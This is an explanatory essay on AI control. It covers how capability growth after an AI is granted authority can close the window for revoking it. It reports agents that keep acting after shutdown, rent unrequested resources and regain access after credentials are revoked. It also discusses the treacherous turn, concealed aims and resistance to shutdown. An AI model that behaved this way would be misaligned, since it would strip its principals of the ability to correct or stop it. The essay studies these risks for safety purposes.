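# Capability growth after an AI is granted authority, and how long the grant can be revoked

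## What it means to give an AI authority and to take it back

An AI system holds authority when a person or an organisation lets it act on their behalf, for example by spending their money, running their machines, or making decisions that other people will treat as theirs. They usually intend to be able to withdraw that authority. Whether they can depends partly on how capable the system is when they try, and it may by then be far more capable than the system they approved. Work on this problem draws on computer security, where engineers work out how to end a program's access, and on a longer debate about how people could keep control of machines that outperform them.

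Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its research computing. AI agents already do much of this kind of work. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes a coding agent that sets up the software on a GPU machine (the kind of computer used to train AI models), launches training runs, monitors them and fixes what breaks, while researchers set the goals and make the final decision. In January the imagined company goes further, giving its system a standing instruction to keep the computing cluster busy with useful work, an administrator account, a monthly budget for renting extra machines, and permission to start other agents for parts of the job. The company sets no end date, and its engineers think they could take everything back in an afternoon. In October a research director notices that the system has been renting capacity that no team asked for,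 and the company decides to end the arrangement. An engineer cancels the system's task, disables its account and watches its process exit, but that evening a training job starts on machines the system had reserved with a cloud provider the week before.

The company is the principal, the person or body that gives an AI authority and intends to be able to withdraw it. The AI system is the delegate, a term that also covers a group of systems working under one authority. (Lawyers and economists would call it the agent, but in AI an "agent" is any model that acts through software tools.) The company's decision in January was a grant, which let the delegate act on the company's behalf within some scope and for some time.

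Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that delegation involves handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. They sort tasks by, among other things, how long they last and whether they can be undone, as drafting an email can but deleting a database can't. Whether a grant of authority can be revoked is a separate question from whether the actions taken under it can be undone. For example, the company might be able to stop any single job on the cluster but still be unable to get the cluster back.

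Whether principals can force an AI delegate to give up its authority depends on the capability gap, which is how far the delegate exceeds them, with whatever help they have, in the abilities that bear on resisting or avoiding revocation. Skill at finding security flaws, moving work between machines or persuading staff that a shutdown would cost too much widens the gap, while skill at protein design does not. An engineer with good monitoring software and a second AI system to read the logs faces a smaller gap than an engineer alone. A large gap does not mean that the delegate will resist. A corrigible delegate, one disposed to accept correction, shutdown or loss of authority, might hand back a computing cluster however far it had outgrown the company's engineers. But the company would be relying on the delegate's disposition, because it could no longer force the outcome.

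### Genies and sovereigns

The company could have made a narrower grant. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of powerful AI by their instructions. A genie carries out a command, such as "Run this experiment on eight machines and report back", then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. An AI told to "keep the cluster busy with useful work" is a sovereign because its task is open-ended. The term covers even modest roles, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes an AI that simply works at an office.

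Capability growth after the grant matters more for a sovereign than for a genie because the principal has to intervene to stop a sovereign. Each command to a genie is in effect a new grant, made when the principal knows, or can find out, what the genie can do that day. If the genie has become worryingly capable, the principal can withhold the next command, which works as long as the genie keeps waiting. A sovereign is still working in October because of a judgement the company made in January. Withholding instructions doesn't stop it, so the company has to act against a running system that has all the abilities it has gained by October.

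Bostrom thought the line between a genie and a sovereign was a fine one, since each could more or less emulate the other. He held that they differ as approaches to control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. A genie told to "keep the cluster full until I tell you otherwise" acts like a sovereign, because the command never finishes. So does one whose manager approves four hundred requests a day without reading them. Human supervision is slow, which creates steady pressure toward such arrangements. *Superintelligence 15* raises the worry that closely overseen systems might be unable to compete with more autonomous ones, even where the burden of oversight is small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. A principal therefore learns less from the label on a grant than from how long the delegate acts between real decisions by the principal.

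### Formal and effective revocation

Formal revocation is declaring the grant over, as the company did when the engineer disabled the account in October. Effective revocation is ending the delegate's power to act under the grant, including through copies, sub-agents and resources it has gained. The training job that evening showed that the company had not achieved this. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, draws a similar distinction within firms between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. The company's board kept the right to decide about the cluster throughout, even while the training job ran.

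Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American law on acting for others, a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. (There are exceptions, such as a power given as security for a debt.) A supplier who reasonably believes that the agent still speaks for the principal may be able to hold the principal to a deal, because ending the agent's actual authority does not by itself end the appearance of it. Notice works as well as it does because a human agent who ignores it has something to lose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that software agents lack the careers, reputations and professional obligations that make delegated power tolerable among people. For an AI delegate, notice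 is just another input, so some mechanism has to enforce the revocation.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used open-source frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. In none of them did the controls fully do what their names imply. In all five frameworks that can hold an action for human approval, a second action in the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a person who clicked "reject" might be rejecting something already done. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models and unmodified frameworks. That figure is a poor guide to everyday rates, because on a more natural set of tasks the models took such actions one at a time and did not trigger the flaw. The flaw was in the frameworks, and no model in these tests was trying to evade anything.

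The company's difficulty in October was a larger version of this, spread over several organisations. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, analyse what an operator learns from the usual signs that an agent has stopped:

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still be live |
|---|---|---|
| The system handling a task acknowledges a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | The underlying work, its sub-agents, messages already passed on |
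| The process exits | One program has ended | Remote tasks, queued jobs, timers, separate credentials |
| The issuer revokes an access token | That token no longer works with its issuer | Credentials derived from it, work that others accepted under it |

The engineer saw all three signs. In Zhu and Wang's central example, an agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider before anyone tries to stop it. The controller then collects every sign in the table, and a remote worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a real effect. Shutting down everything the agent touched would be a poor remedy, because the remote worker may also be doing legitimate work under someone else's authority.

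Zhu and Wang's remedy has two main steps. The principal first retires the authority at its source, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that could carry out a consequential action then sets up its own barrier against requests that rest on the retired authority. Zhu and Wang tested the steps separately on an action that a worker had already scheduled. In both runs with cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through. It also went through when they retired the authority without setting up a barrier. With both steps in place, the service refused the action in two runs out of two. The barrier was therefore what stopped the late action. The test cannot show how commercial services behave, because it had only 17 scripted cases on a local system, with inert records standing in for purchases or deployments.

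The method also requires the principal to account for every message still in transit between services. If an outside service cannot report its state, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not turn it into success. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the routes by which the delegate can act. Zhu and Wang allow for a hostile agent that builds long chains of sub-agents, schedules delayed callbacks and tries to act before the cancellation takes effect. They assume that it cannot forge signatures or act through a route missing from the list. Finding unlisted routes is one of the abilities that make up the capability gap, so the assumption about routes becomes less safe as the gap grows. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's own tests had misused an internal software service, and in July 2026 OpenAI revoked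 their credentials and rebuilt the service, but agents regained internet access through it by other means.

### Four ways the gap widens

Nine months pass between the company's judgement of its delegate and its attempt to remove it, and the delegate can learn on the job in that time. It can keep notes on which suppliers deliver and which managers approve requests quickly, and write tools for recurring problems. Its developer may also train it further on records of its work. Microsoft's *EvoLib*, a research system, turns experience into a growing library of reusable skills. Lasting changes to the model itself are harder, since teaching a model new tasks often degrades its performance on old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites this problem as the reason current language models are largely static, and warns that progress on it could undermine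 rules that rely on assessing a fixed model. Agents that learn through notes and tools can also lose abilities as they adapt. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) examines how this happens and proposes a way to preserve those abilities. A delegate that learns on the job therefore won't necessarily become more capable, though researchers are working to reduce this forgetting.

Even without becoming more intelligent, the delegate can gain resources such as money, computing power, copies of itself and access to more systems. A hundred copies can attend to a hundred machines at once, a budget can pay for computers that the company does not own, and an administrator's password issued for one repair may also give access to other systems. A delegate that manages research computing will tend to accumulate these resources by doing its job well, because each successful month is a reason to trust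 it with more. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explores an extreme case, in which agents could earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. A company could not stop such an agent by cutting off its budget.

A stronger successor may take over under the same grant. Often this will be a routine upgrade, with the company switching the account to the vendor's new model. A delegate with control of research computing might also help build its successor, which could then build another, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the law of agency, authority belongs to a particular agent and ends when that agent dies. A software account has no such rule, so whatever system runs behind it inherits the passwords, the budget and the standing instruction. Shajari argues that authority should not carry over merely because the identity is the same if the model, memory,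 tools or sub-agents behind it have changed in a way that bears on that authority. The evidence that justified the grant may have been about a different system.

The last of the four routes is the principals' loss of skill. The capability gap measures the delegate against its principals, so it widens when they lose skill, even if the delegate has not changed. The engineers who could have taken the cluster back in an afternoon in January have had no practice since. Two have left, new staff have never scheduled a job by hand, and the manual describes an arrangement of machines that the delegate replaced in the spring. This route may be the hardest to notice, because nothing fails while the delegate is working well.

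### The gap on the first day is a lower bound

Each of these routes adds to whatever capability gap existed when the principal made the grant. The central claim about open-ended grants is therefore that the gap on the day of the grant is only a lower bound on the later gap. A principal who tests whether the grant could be revoked from today's delegate is testing the easiest case.

The claim that the gap widens has exceptions, because delegates can lose abilities and principals can gain them. A company that keeps buying better monitoring, or that sets other AI systems it has reason to trust to watch the delegate, may hold the gap steady or narrow it. But that takes continuing effort and money, while the gap can widen in the ordinary course of business. The claim works best as a planning rule, under which a principal expects at least the present gap and counts on a smaller one only for a specific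 reason. Even the present gap may be larger than it looks, because an evaluation before deployment covers the delegate with the tools and permissions it has at that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that such findings become incomplete once a deployment acquires new tools or responsibilities.

The company can formally revoke the grant at any time by declaring it over, but effective revocation may have a deadline. The revocation window is the period after a grant during which effective revocation is still possible. It closes when the gap passes the failure threshold, beyond which an attempt at revocation would probably fail. If the delegate stops growing more capable, or stays corrigible, the window may never close.

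In the research cluster example, the company could easily have revoked the delegate's authority in January. It probably still could in October, with some days' work and the cooperation of a cloud provider. A year or two later, the same attempt might fail outright. No particular event has to mark the change, because nobody has a reason to test whether the authority can be revoked while the delegate is performing well. The company would also have to start before revocation became impossible, because the process takes time. It didn't notice the rented machines until October, and it then had to decide what to do and track down every job, account and reservation while the delegate could keep growing.

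## How to calculate the time in which a grant can still be revoked

A simple model gives the latest date on which the company in the research cluster example could start revoking the grant and still succeed. Its numbers are invented, but it illustrates how the time available depends on a few quantities that a principal could try to estimate.

The model treats the capability gap as a ratio. A gap of 2 means that the delegate is twice as capable as its principals in the abilities that bear on revocation. G₀ is the gap on the day of the grant, G* is the failure threshold, and D is the doubling time, here the time in which the gap doubles. If D stays constant, the revocation window W is

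W = D × log₂(G*/G₀)

The logarithm counts how many times the gap has to double to grow from its starting value to the threshold. Suppose an attempt to take back the cluster would probably fail once the gap had grown to eight times its January size, and the gap doubles every four months. Getting to eight takes three doublings, so the window is 12 months.

The company also needs time to respond, R, which might be six months: three to notice a problem, one to decide what to do, and two to track down every job, account and reservation. It then has to begin by W − R, which is month 6. By then the gap has grown about 2.8-fold, far short of eightfold, and an engineer who took back a few machines as a test would probably succeed. But a response that began in month 7 would end in month 13, after the window had closed.

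The response time includes the time it takes to notice a problem, so it is counted from when the problem arises. If a problem first arises in month 7, it is too late to revoke the grant, even if everyone then works at their usual speed. If the company had decided in advance to end the grant on a set date, it would need only the last two months of work and could begin in month 10.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI systems gaining political control of the world in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The date that matters for planning is when people lose the ability to change the outcome, which could be years before the takeover. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition stops anyone from keeping them out of positions of power. The deadline depends on who is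 acting and by what means. A company that can ask its cloud provider to cut the power to rented machines has a higher failure threshold, and so a later deadline, than one that can only disable accounts.

Better defences raise the threshold G*, but the window grows only with the logarithm of G*. Doubling G* adds one doubling time to the window, or four months, whether the threshold was eight times the starting gap or eighty. If the gap in January was really twice what the company thought, the window is four months shorter, at eight months, and the company has to begin by month 2. Cutting a month from the response time makes the deadline a month later at any rate of growth.

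The average window is a poor guide to the deadline. If the company thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or two, the window is either 12 months or six. The average is nine months, which would mean beginning a six-month response by month 3. But if the doubling time is two months, that response ends in month 9, three months too late. To finish in time, the company would have to begin on the day it made the grant. Beginning too late is also the worse mistake, because the company may lose the cluster rather than some months of useful work.

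### Growth that speeds itself up

The doubling time may not stay constant. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offered a formula for how fast a system improves, which *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the same reading group, sets out:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into progress. If recalcitrance stays the same and human researchers supply a fixed amount of effort, the system improves by the same amount each month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its capability, the doubling time is constant. For the doubling time to shrink, effort has to grow faster than capability, or recalcitrance has to fall.

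Here is what these patterns mean for the company, if its own abilities stand still and the first doubling always takes four months:

| How the gap grows | Months taken by each doubling | Window in months | Latest month to begin | Growth in the gap by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each month | 4, 8, 16 | 28 | 22 | 6.5-fold |
| With a constant doubling time | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6 | 2.8-fold |
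| With each doubling taking half as long as the last | 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 | 1.2-fold |

(The last figure assumes a steady percentage rate of growth within the first doubling.) A company that measured the gap in January and again in May would find that it had doubled, whichever pattern the growth followed. If growth was accelerating, the last date to begin had already passed in February.

Bostrom expected growth to speed up after the crossover, the point when the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how much that requires. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its own staff might save 0.05% of their working time, so the improvement would hardly speed up the next one. *Superintelligence 6* calls Bostrom's case for a fast transition weak, because more effort going into a project doesn't show that the project will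 come to supply most of its own inputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, quotes Bostrom as saying that his equations are "intended for illustration only". In one of his examples intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, and he added that its assumption of constant recalcitrance (difficulty of improving the system) would fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

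*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) describes a model with the same halving pattern as the table, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so they then work twice as fast and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take less than another four. Raising the failure threshold from eight times the starting gap to a thousand times would therefore lengthen the company's window by less than a month. With a response time of six months, the company would have to begin by month 2 however good its defences were.

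Ord doubts such a pattern could continue for long. He distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long it takes for one AI to help produce a better one. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, however much each generation adds. Ord thinks this is unlikely because some steps, such as designing a better training process, seem to need a minimum amount of time.

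A minimum generation time would help the company only if the threshold for the gap was high. Suppose each generation doubles the gap and none can take less than a month. The gap then reaches a thousand times its starting size in month 14 instead of month 8, but it still reaches eight times its starting size in month 7, before the minimum has made any difference.

A window can also close early if growth never heads toward infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. A capability gap that followed this pattern would pass eight times its starting size in the seventh month. Someone who saw only the first month's 10% and assumed it would continue would expect the window to last almost 22 months. A one-time change of speed could also be enough. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing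 the shape of its progress. The company's doubling time would fall from four months to 12 days and its window to about five weeks, so a six-month response would fail even if it began on the first day.

Doubling times have shrunk before. The human population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in year 0, and its later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. More people produced more ideas for growing food, which supported still more people.

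AI software could follow a similar path if each doubling of research effort more than doubled its performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly even odds that this loop would produce accelerating progress. It also describes how the loop could fade if the first AI researchers doubled the performance of the next generation, but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains kept shrinking. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence inconclusive but recommends that developers prepare for acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the studies so far have relied on flawed data and models. A principal therefore can't rule out the bottom row of the table, which sets the earliest deadline.

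### When a stronger successor takes over

Ord points out that these feedback loops raise a delegate's capability in steps, because each round has to finish before it produces a better system. The principal sees a step when a successor takes over the delegate's account, and the gap can then jump in a day.

If the gap has a constant doubling time D, a sudden increase in the gap by a factor of J before the window closes shortens the window by D × log₂(J). If the company's vendor replaced the delegate in month 3 with a model that made the gap four times as large, the window would shorten by eight months and close in month 4. A six-month response would have had to begin two months before the company made the grant. The same upgrade in month 5 would increase the gap from about 2.4 to 9.5 times its starting size and close the window that day, although the company believed it had until month 6 to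 begin responding.

Past growth in the gap doesn't show how much the next upgrade will widen it. But an upgrade happens on a particular date, so a company that makes the switch itself can test the successor while the old model still holds the account. It loses that chance if the vendor changes the model without notice, or if the delegate puts its own successor to work.

### When the gap stops growing or shrinks

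The gap on the first day is a lower bound on the later gap only while nothing stops or reverses its growth. The company could stop most of the growth by freezing the delegate's model, memory, tools, permissions, budget and number of copies. If the company's staff also kept their skills, the gap would stay the same and the window for revoking the grant would not close.

Freezing only part of this may not be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the number of AI systems running at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because computing power would grow 2.5-fold and the cost of running each system would fall tenfold. Some of that saving comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply. A company that froze its delegate's level of ability but let it switch to cheaper models could therefore end up with many more copies on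 the same budget. Better tools can also let a fixed model do more, though Ord expects these gains to level off. He thinks an agent that kept redesigning the software around its own model might make some improvements, but would be very unlikely to keep improving without limit while the model stayed the same.

The gap can also shrink when the delegate loses resources. If the company cut the delegate's budget and withdrew its administrator account, and this halved the gap, the window would lengthen by one doubling time, or four months. The delegate must actually lose the resources, however, and a budget cut does not take back machines it has already reserved.

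Principals can gain abilities too, and because the gap is a ratio, its growth depends on how fast they improve relative to the delegate. If the delegate's capability doubles every four months and the capability of the company's engineers, using their tools, doubles every 12, the gap doubles every six months and the window grows from 12 months to 18. If the engineers could match the delegate's pace, the gap would not grow.

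People are unlikely to improve that quickly without help from other AI systems, and that help has to be trustworthy. A monitor built on the same model as the delegate might share its faults or side with it. *AI for AI safety* describes a hoped-for "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have in place. The essay acknowledges that it is unclear whether people can benefit from such a period, especially for long.

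AI help may do more to slow the growth of the gap than to shorten the response time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI advisers will be useful but that good decisions will still depend on the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions. It compares rapid technological change to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the cluster example, a reliable monitor might cut the time to notice from three months to about a day, but deciding would still take a month and the work two months. The last date to begin would then move from month 6 to about month 9, or from month 1 to about month 4 if growth were accelerating.

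### What the model leaves out

An AI's abilities can grow at different rates. MIRI notes that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity only to keep his model simple, and asks whether other abilities would keep up or lag far behind if a system's programming skill took off. A delegate might become much better at finding security flaws while its ability to persuade staff hardly changed. A more careful calculation would estimate, for each way revocation could fail, how long the grant can still be revoked, and plan for the shortest time. Even the shortest estimate could be too long, because a delegate might combine two abilities to prevent revocation when neither would be enough alone.

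Confusing a logarithmic scale with a linear one can also put the deadline in the wrong place. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. Elo, the usual rating for players, is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and doubles every four months, and the threshold is 16. The gap will reach the threshold in month 12. On a scale that counts doublings, the gap starts at 1 and the threshold is 4. An analyst who saw the score rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and expected it to keep doubling, would predict that it would reach the threshold in month 8. On a different scale, the same kind of mistake could make the predicted date too late.

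Some measures can also rise quickly but be poor indicators of whether a grant can still be revoked. If a system's reliability improves from 99% to 99.9%, it can do about ten times as much work between mistakes, but it may be no better at keeping an account that its principal wants back.

The threshold is at least as hard to estimate as the gap. If the company thought the threshold was equally likely to be 2 or 32 times the starting gap, the window would be either 4 or 20 months. The average is again 12, but there would be a 50% chance that the window was shorter than the company's response time, in which case no starting date would be early enough. The chance of revoking the grant successfully also probably falls gradually, so a principal has to choose how much risk of failure to accept.

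Finally, the threshold can move during the grant. Better monitoring or an agreement with a cloud provider can raise it, and dependence on the delegate can lower it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter imagines a stock-trading AI whose investments are arranged so that many powerful institutions would face financial disaster if it were stopped and make money if it continued. Those institutions would have reason to oppose a shutdown, and their opposition would grow with their stake even if the AI became no more capable.

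## The view that an open-ended grant should be treated as permanent

A principal that can't tell when the revocation window will close can plan as if it had already closed. On this view, an open-ended grant of authority to a system that can grow is a permanent transfer, so a principal should make one only if it would be content for the delegate and any successor to keep the authority for good. In the research cluster example, the company would have had to ask in January whether it wanted its AI system to run the cluster forever, and to make a narrower grant or none if it didn't.

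A simple inequality shows what this commits a principal to. Let B be the benefit of the grant, p the chance that the delegate goes wrong, L the loss if it then keeps its authority, and r the chance that revocation works. The grant is worth making if

B > p × (1 − r) × L

Suppose the grant's benefit B is $1 million, and the probability p that it leads to a loss L of $20 million is 10% unless the company revokes it. If the chance r of revoking it is 80%, the expected loss is $400,000 and the company should go ahead. Treating the grant as permanent means setting r to zero, in which case the expected loss is $2 million and the company should refuse.

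r is the chance that revocation works when the delegate has gone wrong, so it could be low for the cluster even though the engineers could have taken the cluster back for much of the year. They might easily take it back from a delegate that cooperates, but have no chance against one that waited until it could keep the cluster. The best arguments for treating an open-ended grant as permanent are reasons to expect a low r when a principal would need to revoke.

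### Why good behaviour may prove little

Bostrom called one such reason the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its principals wanted it to have. While it is weak, its principals can shut it down or retrain it if it openly pursues those aims, so an AI that understands this has a reason to behave well. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at behaving well, and its principals take its improving record as a sign of safety and give it more freedom. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it begins to act on its own aims without warning.

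*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, ties the change in behavior to capability thresholds, such as the level at which an agent can resist shutdown. That level is the failure threshold, so the delegate loses its reason to behave well at about the time its principals can no longer respond.

In Bostrom's illustration, self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they become smarter, military robots cause less collateral damage, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a promising general system in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and the results are as good as they could be. The evidence is genuine, but all of it comes from systems below the threshold.

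A clean record might give the company little evidence that its delegate is aligned. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the company starts with a 10% suspicion that the delegate is misaligned, and that an aligned delegate would certainly behave well for nine months. If a misaligned delegate would make no effort to hide its aims and had a 20% chance of a clean record, nine good months would cut the company's suspicion to about 2%. If it would hide its aims and had a 95% chance, the same nine months would cut the suspicion only to about 9.5%.

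Some versions of the turn don't depend on the AI wanting to survive. Bostrom imagined an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that teaches the engineers a false lesson and leads them to trust the successor more. Revoking one delegate's authority would then give no assurance about the next one.

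The argument requires only that the AI's goal stops matching the principal's wishes at some higher level of ability, and that the AI notices the mismatch and has reason to hide it. Critics object that the argument assumes hidden hostile aims, but in another of Bostrom's cases the AI starts out hiding nothing. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it may conceal the idea until nobody can stop it.

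Another reply is that a misaligned AI would probably leave people alone or work with them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over each other tend to cooperate or avoid each other. But this requires both sides to have power, and the delegate's growth could take away the principals' power. A delegate could also cooperate with the company on most things and still keep the cluster.

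### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the single-attempt argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. "After" begins once it could kill everyone if it preferred to. They argue that developers have to align AI Before and that the alignment has to hold After, when a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

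Yudkowsky and Soares compare giving an AI open-ended authority to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, they argue, because the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away. Even if researchers convinced an AI in the laboratory that it had a real chance to take over, predicting its real behaviour from that test would rely on an untested theory of how its mind works and how minds change as AIs grow or build successors.

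The Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls a similar difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicated. The problem applies even to an AI that is sincerely well behaved while people are in charge.

Success is still possible in principle. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The single-attempt argument is also weaker for smaller grants, because a company that loses a cluster survives and other companies can learn from its mistake.

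The best-known reply is that gradual progress gives people many attempts. Clara Collier made this argument in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk, and said it applies even if progress is fairly fast. Collier also described an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability, as a central part of MIRI's account. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes both points.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, developed the reply in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and the discussion below it. He argues that in practice there would be many generations of Bobs, working as interns, then managers, then perhaps mayors, before any ran a country. The turn would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak expects some to be caught, because many copies from several companies would be in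 use. If things end badly, people will have had "many shots and missed them all". The OpenAI agents that regained internet access in July 2026 fit this expectation, since the failure was discovered long before any AI could take over.

But failures can appear suddenly even when capability grows gradually. One commenter imagines an AI whose chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when it thinks its chance has reached 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would act on day 18, with an 18% chance of succeeding, and they could learn from the attempt if it failed.

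Another commenter considers a case in which AIs can reliably hide their aims long before they can take over. Researchers could then study only the less capable AIs that get caught, which might differ from those that can hide their aims.

Gradual growth may still reduce the danger greatly. A commenter on *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's case, thought that a three-year period of work on near-human AI would make a takeover seem about a third as likely, which would divide p in the inequality by about three. But gradual growth can't provide a test of a delegate that knows it could win, so the core of the single-attempt argument still holds. Barak mainly disagrees about how far lessons from earlier systems would carry over. He accepts that if AI were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all of it suddenly turned malicious, the damage could include human extinction.

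### Losing control of an aligned system

The arguments so far depend on misalignment. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people would lose control of a superintelligence even if it were perfectly aligned. Aguirre counts people as having meaningful control over a system only if they can do five things:

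- understand it
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

The company's first attempt at a shutdown, in October, failed.

Aguirre gives three arguments that such control of superintelligence is essentially unattainable. First, control is adversarial, and people would lose a contest with something faster and better at strategy, whatever constraints they began with. Second, even without a contest, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. Third, competition and economic pressure to delegate lead AI developers to undermine careful controls.

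Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of a fast-growing company. While this executive slept for eight hours, nearly 17 days would pass for the company. Similarly, if a principal needed six months to revoke a grant from a delegate running at that speed, the delegate would have the equivalent of 25 years. Discussing the analogy in *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic describes how the company would develop well-meaning ways to work around its boss to get things done. Clark found this quite persuasive, and thought the arguments were getting harder to rebut because problems that Aguirre and others had predicted, such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), now appear in deployed systems. Those correct predictions are a reason to take Aguirre's forecasts seriously, though reward hacking falls far short of a system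 that nobody can shut down.

People can also become unable to use a shutdown switch in practice, even if no one circumvents them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. For such an organisation, r is close to zero even if the delegate would obey at once.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists a key counterargument, that people already own software far superior to them and don't generally seem to lose power by using it. This is good evidence that superiority alone isn't enough to cause a loss of control. But a chess program's superiority doesn't affect whether its owner can switch it off, whereas Aguirre is writing about systems that are superior at nearly everything. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge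 Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a different reply, that even a superintelligence that could manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints to gain decisive control.

Aguirre thinks developers might be able to control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified systems, whose properties they could prove mathematically, and expanded its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states categorically that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. It adds that there should be an "undo" button for putting AI in control, and that some of the paths people are considering don't have one.

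### Whether limits on a grant would hold

If open-ended grants are the problem, a principal might try a grant with firm limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests that idea on a superintelligent system with a role in government. The system works only in a set domain, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and they must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate. He then applies six conditions, and counts a failure on any one of them as enough to make the arrangement inadequate:

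| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for the system's decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The system explains itself to a body that can impose sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
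| Non-domination | The system has no unchecked power to interfere in people's lives, even if it never does so | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system does only what lower levels of government can't, within limits that hold | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the system fails or people switch it off | Fails, but better design might help |

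Subsidiarity bears most directly on whether a limited grant would stay limited. Rost expects legislatures to see how well the system performs and give it more work through a series of votes, each reasonable on its own. In a crisis, the system may act beyond its mandate and get approval afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague. A principal could therefore end up with something close to an open-ended grant without deciding to make one.

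Adding more checks on an AI system might help less than it seems. Rost argues that the checks all weaken together once nobody can judge the system's performance. A central bank, for example, can be opaque about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders, but both of these checks require someone who can judge the bank's performance.

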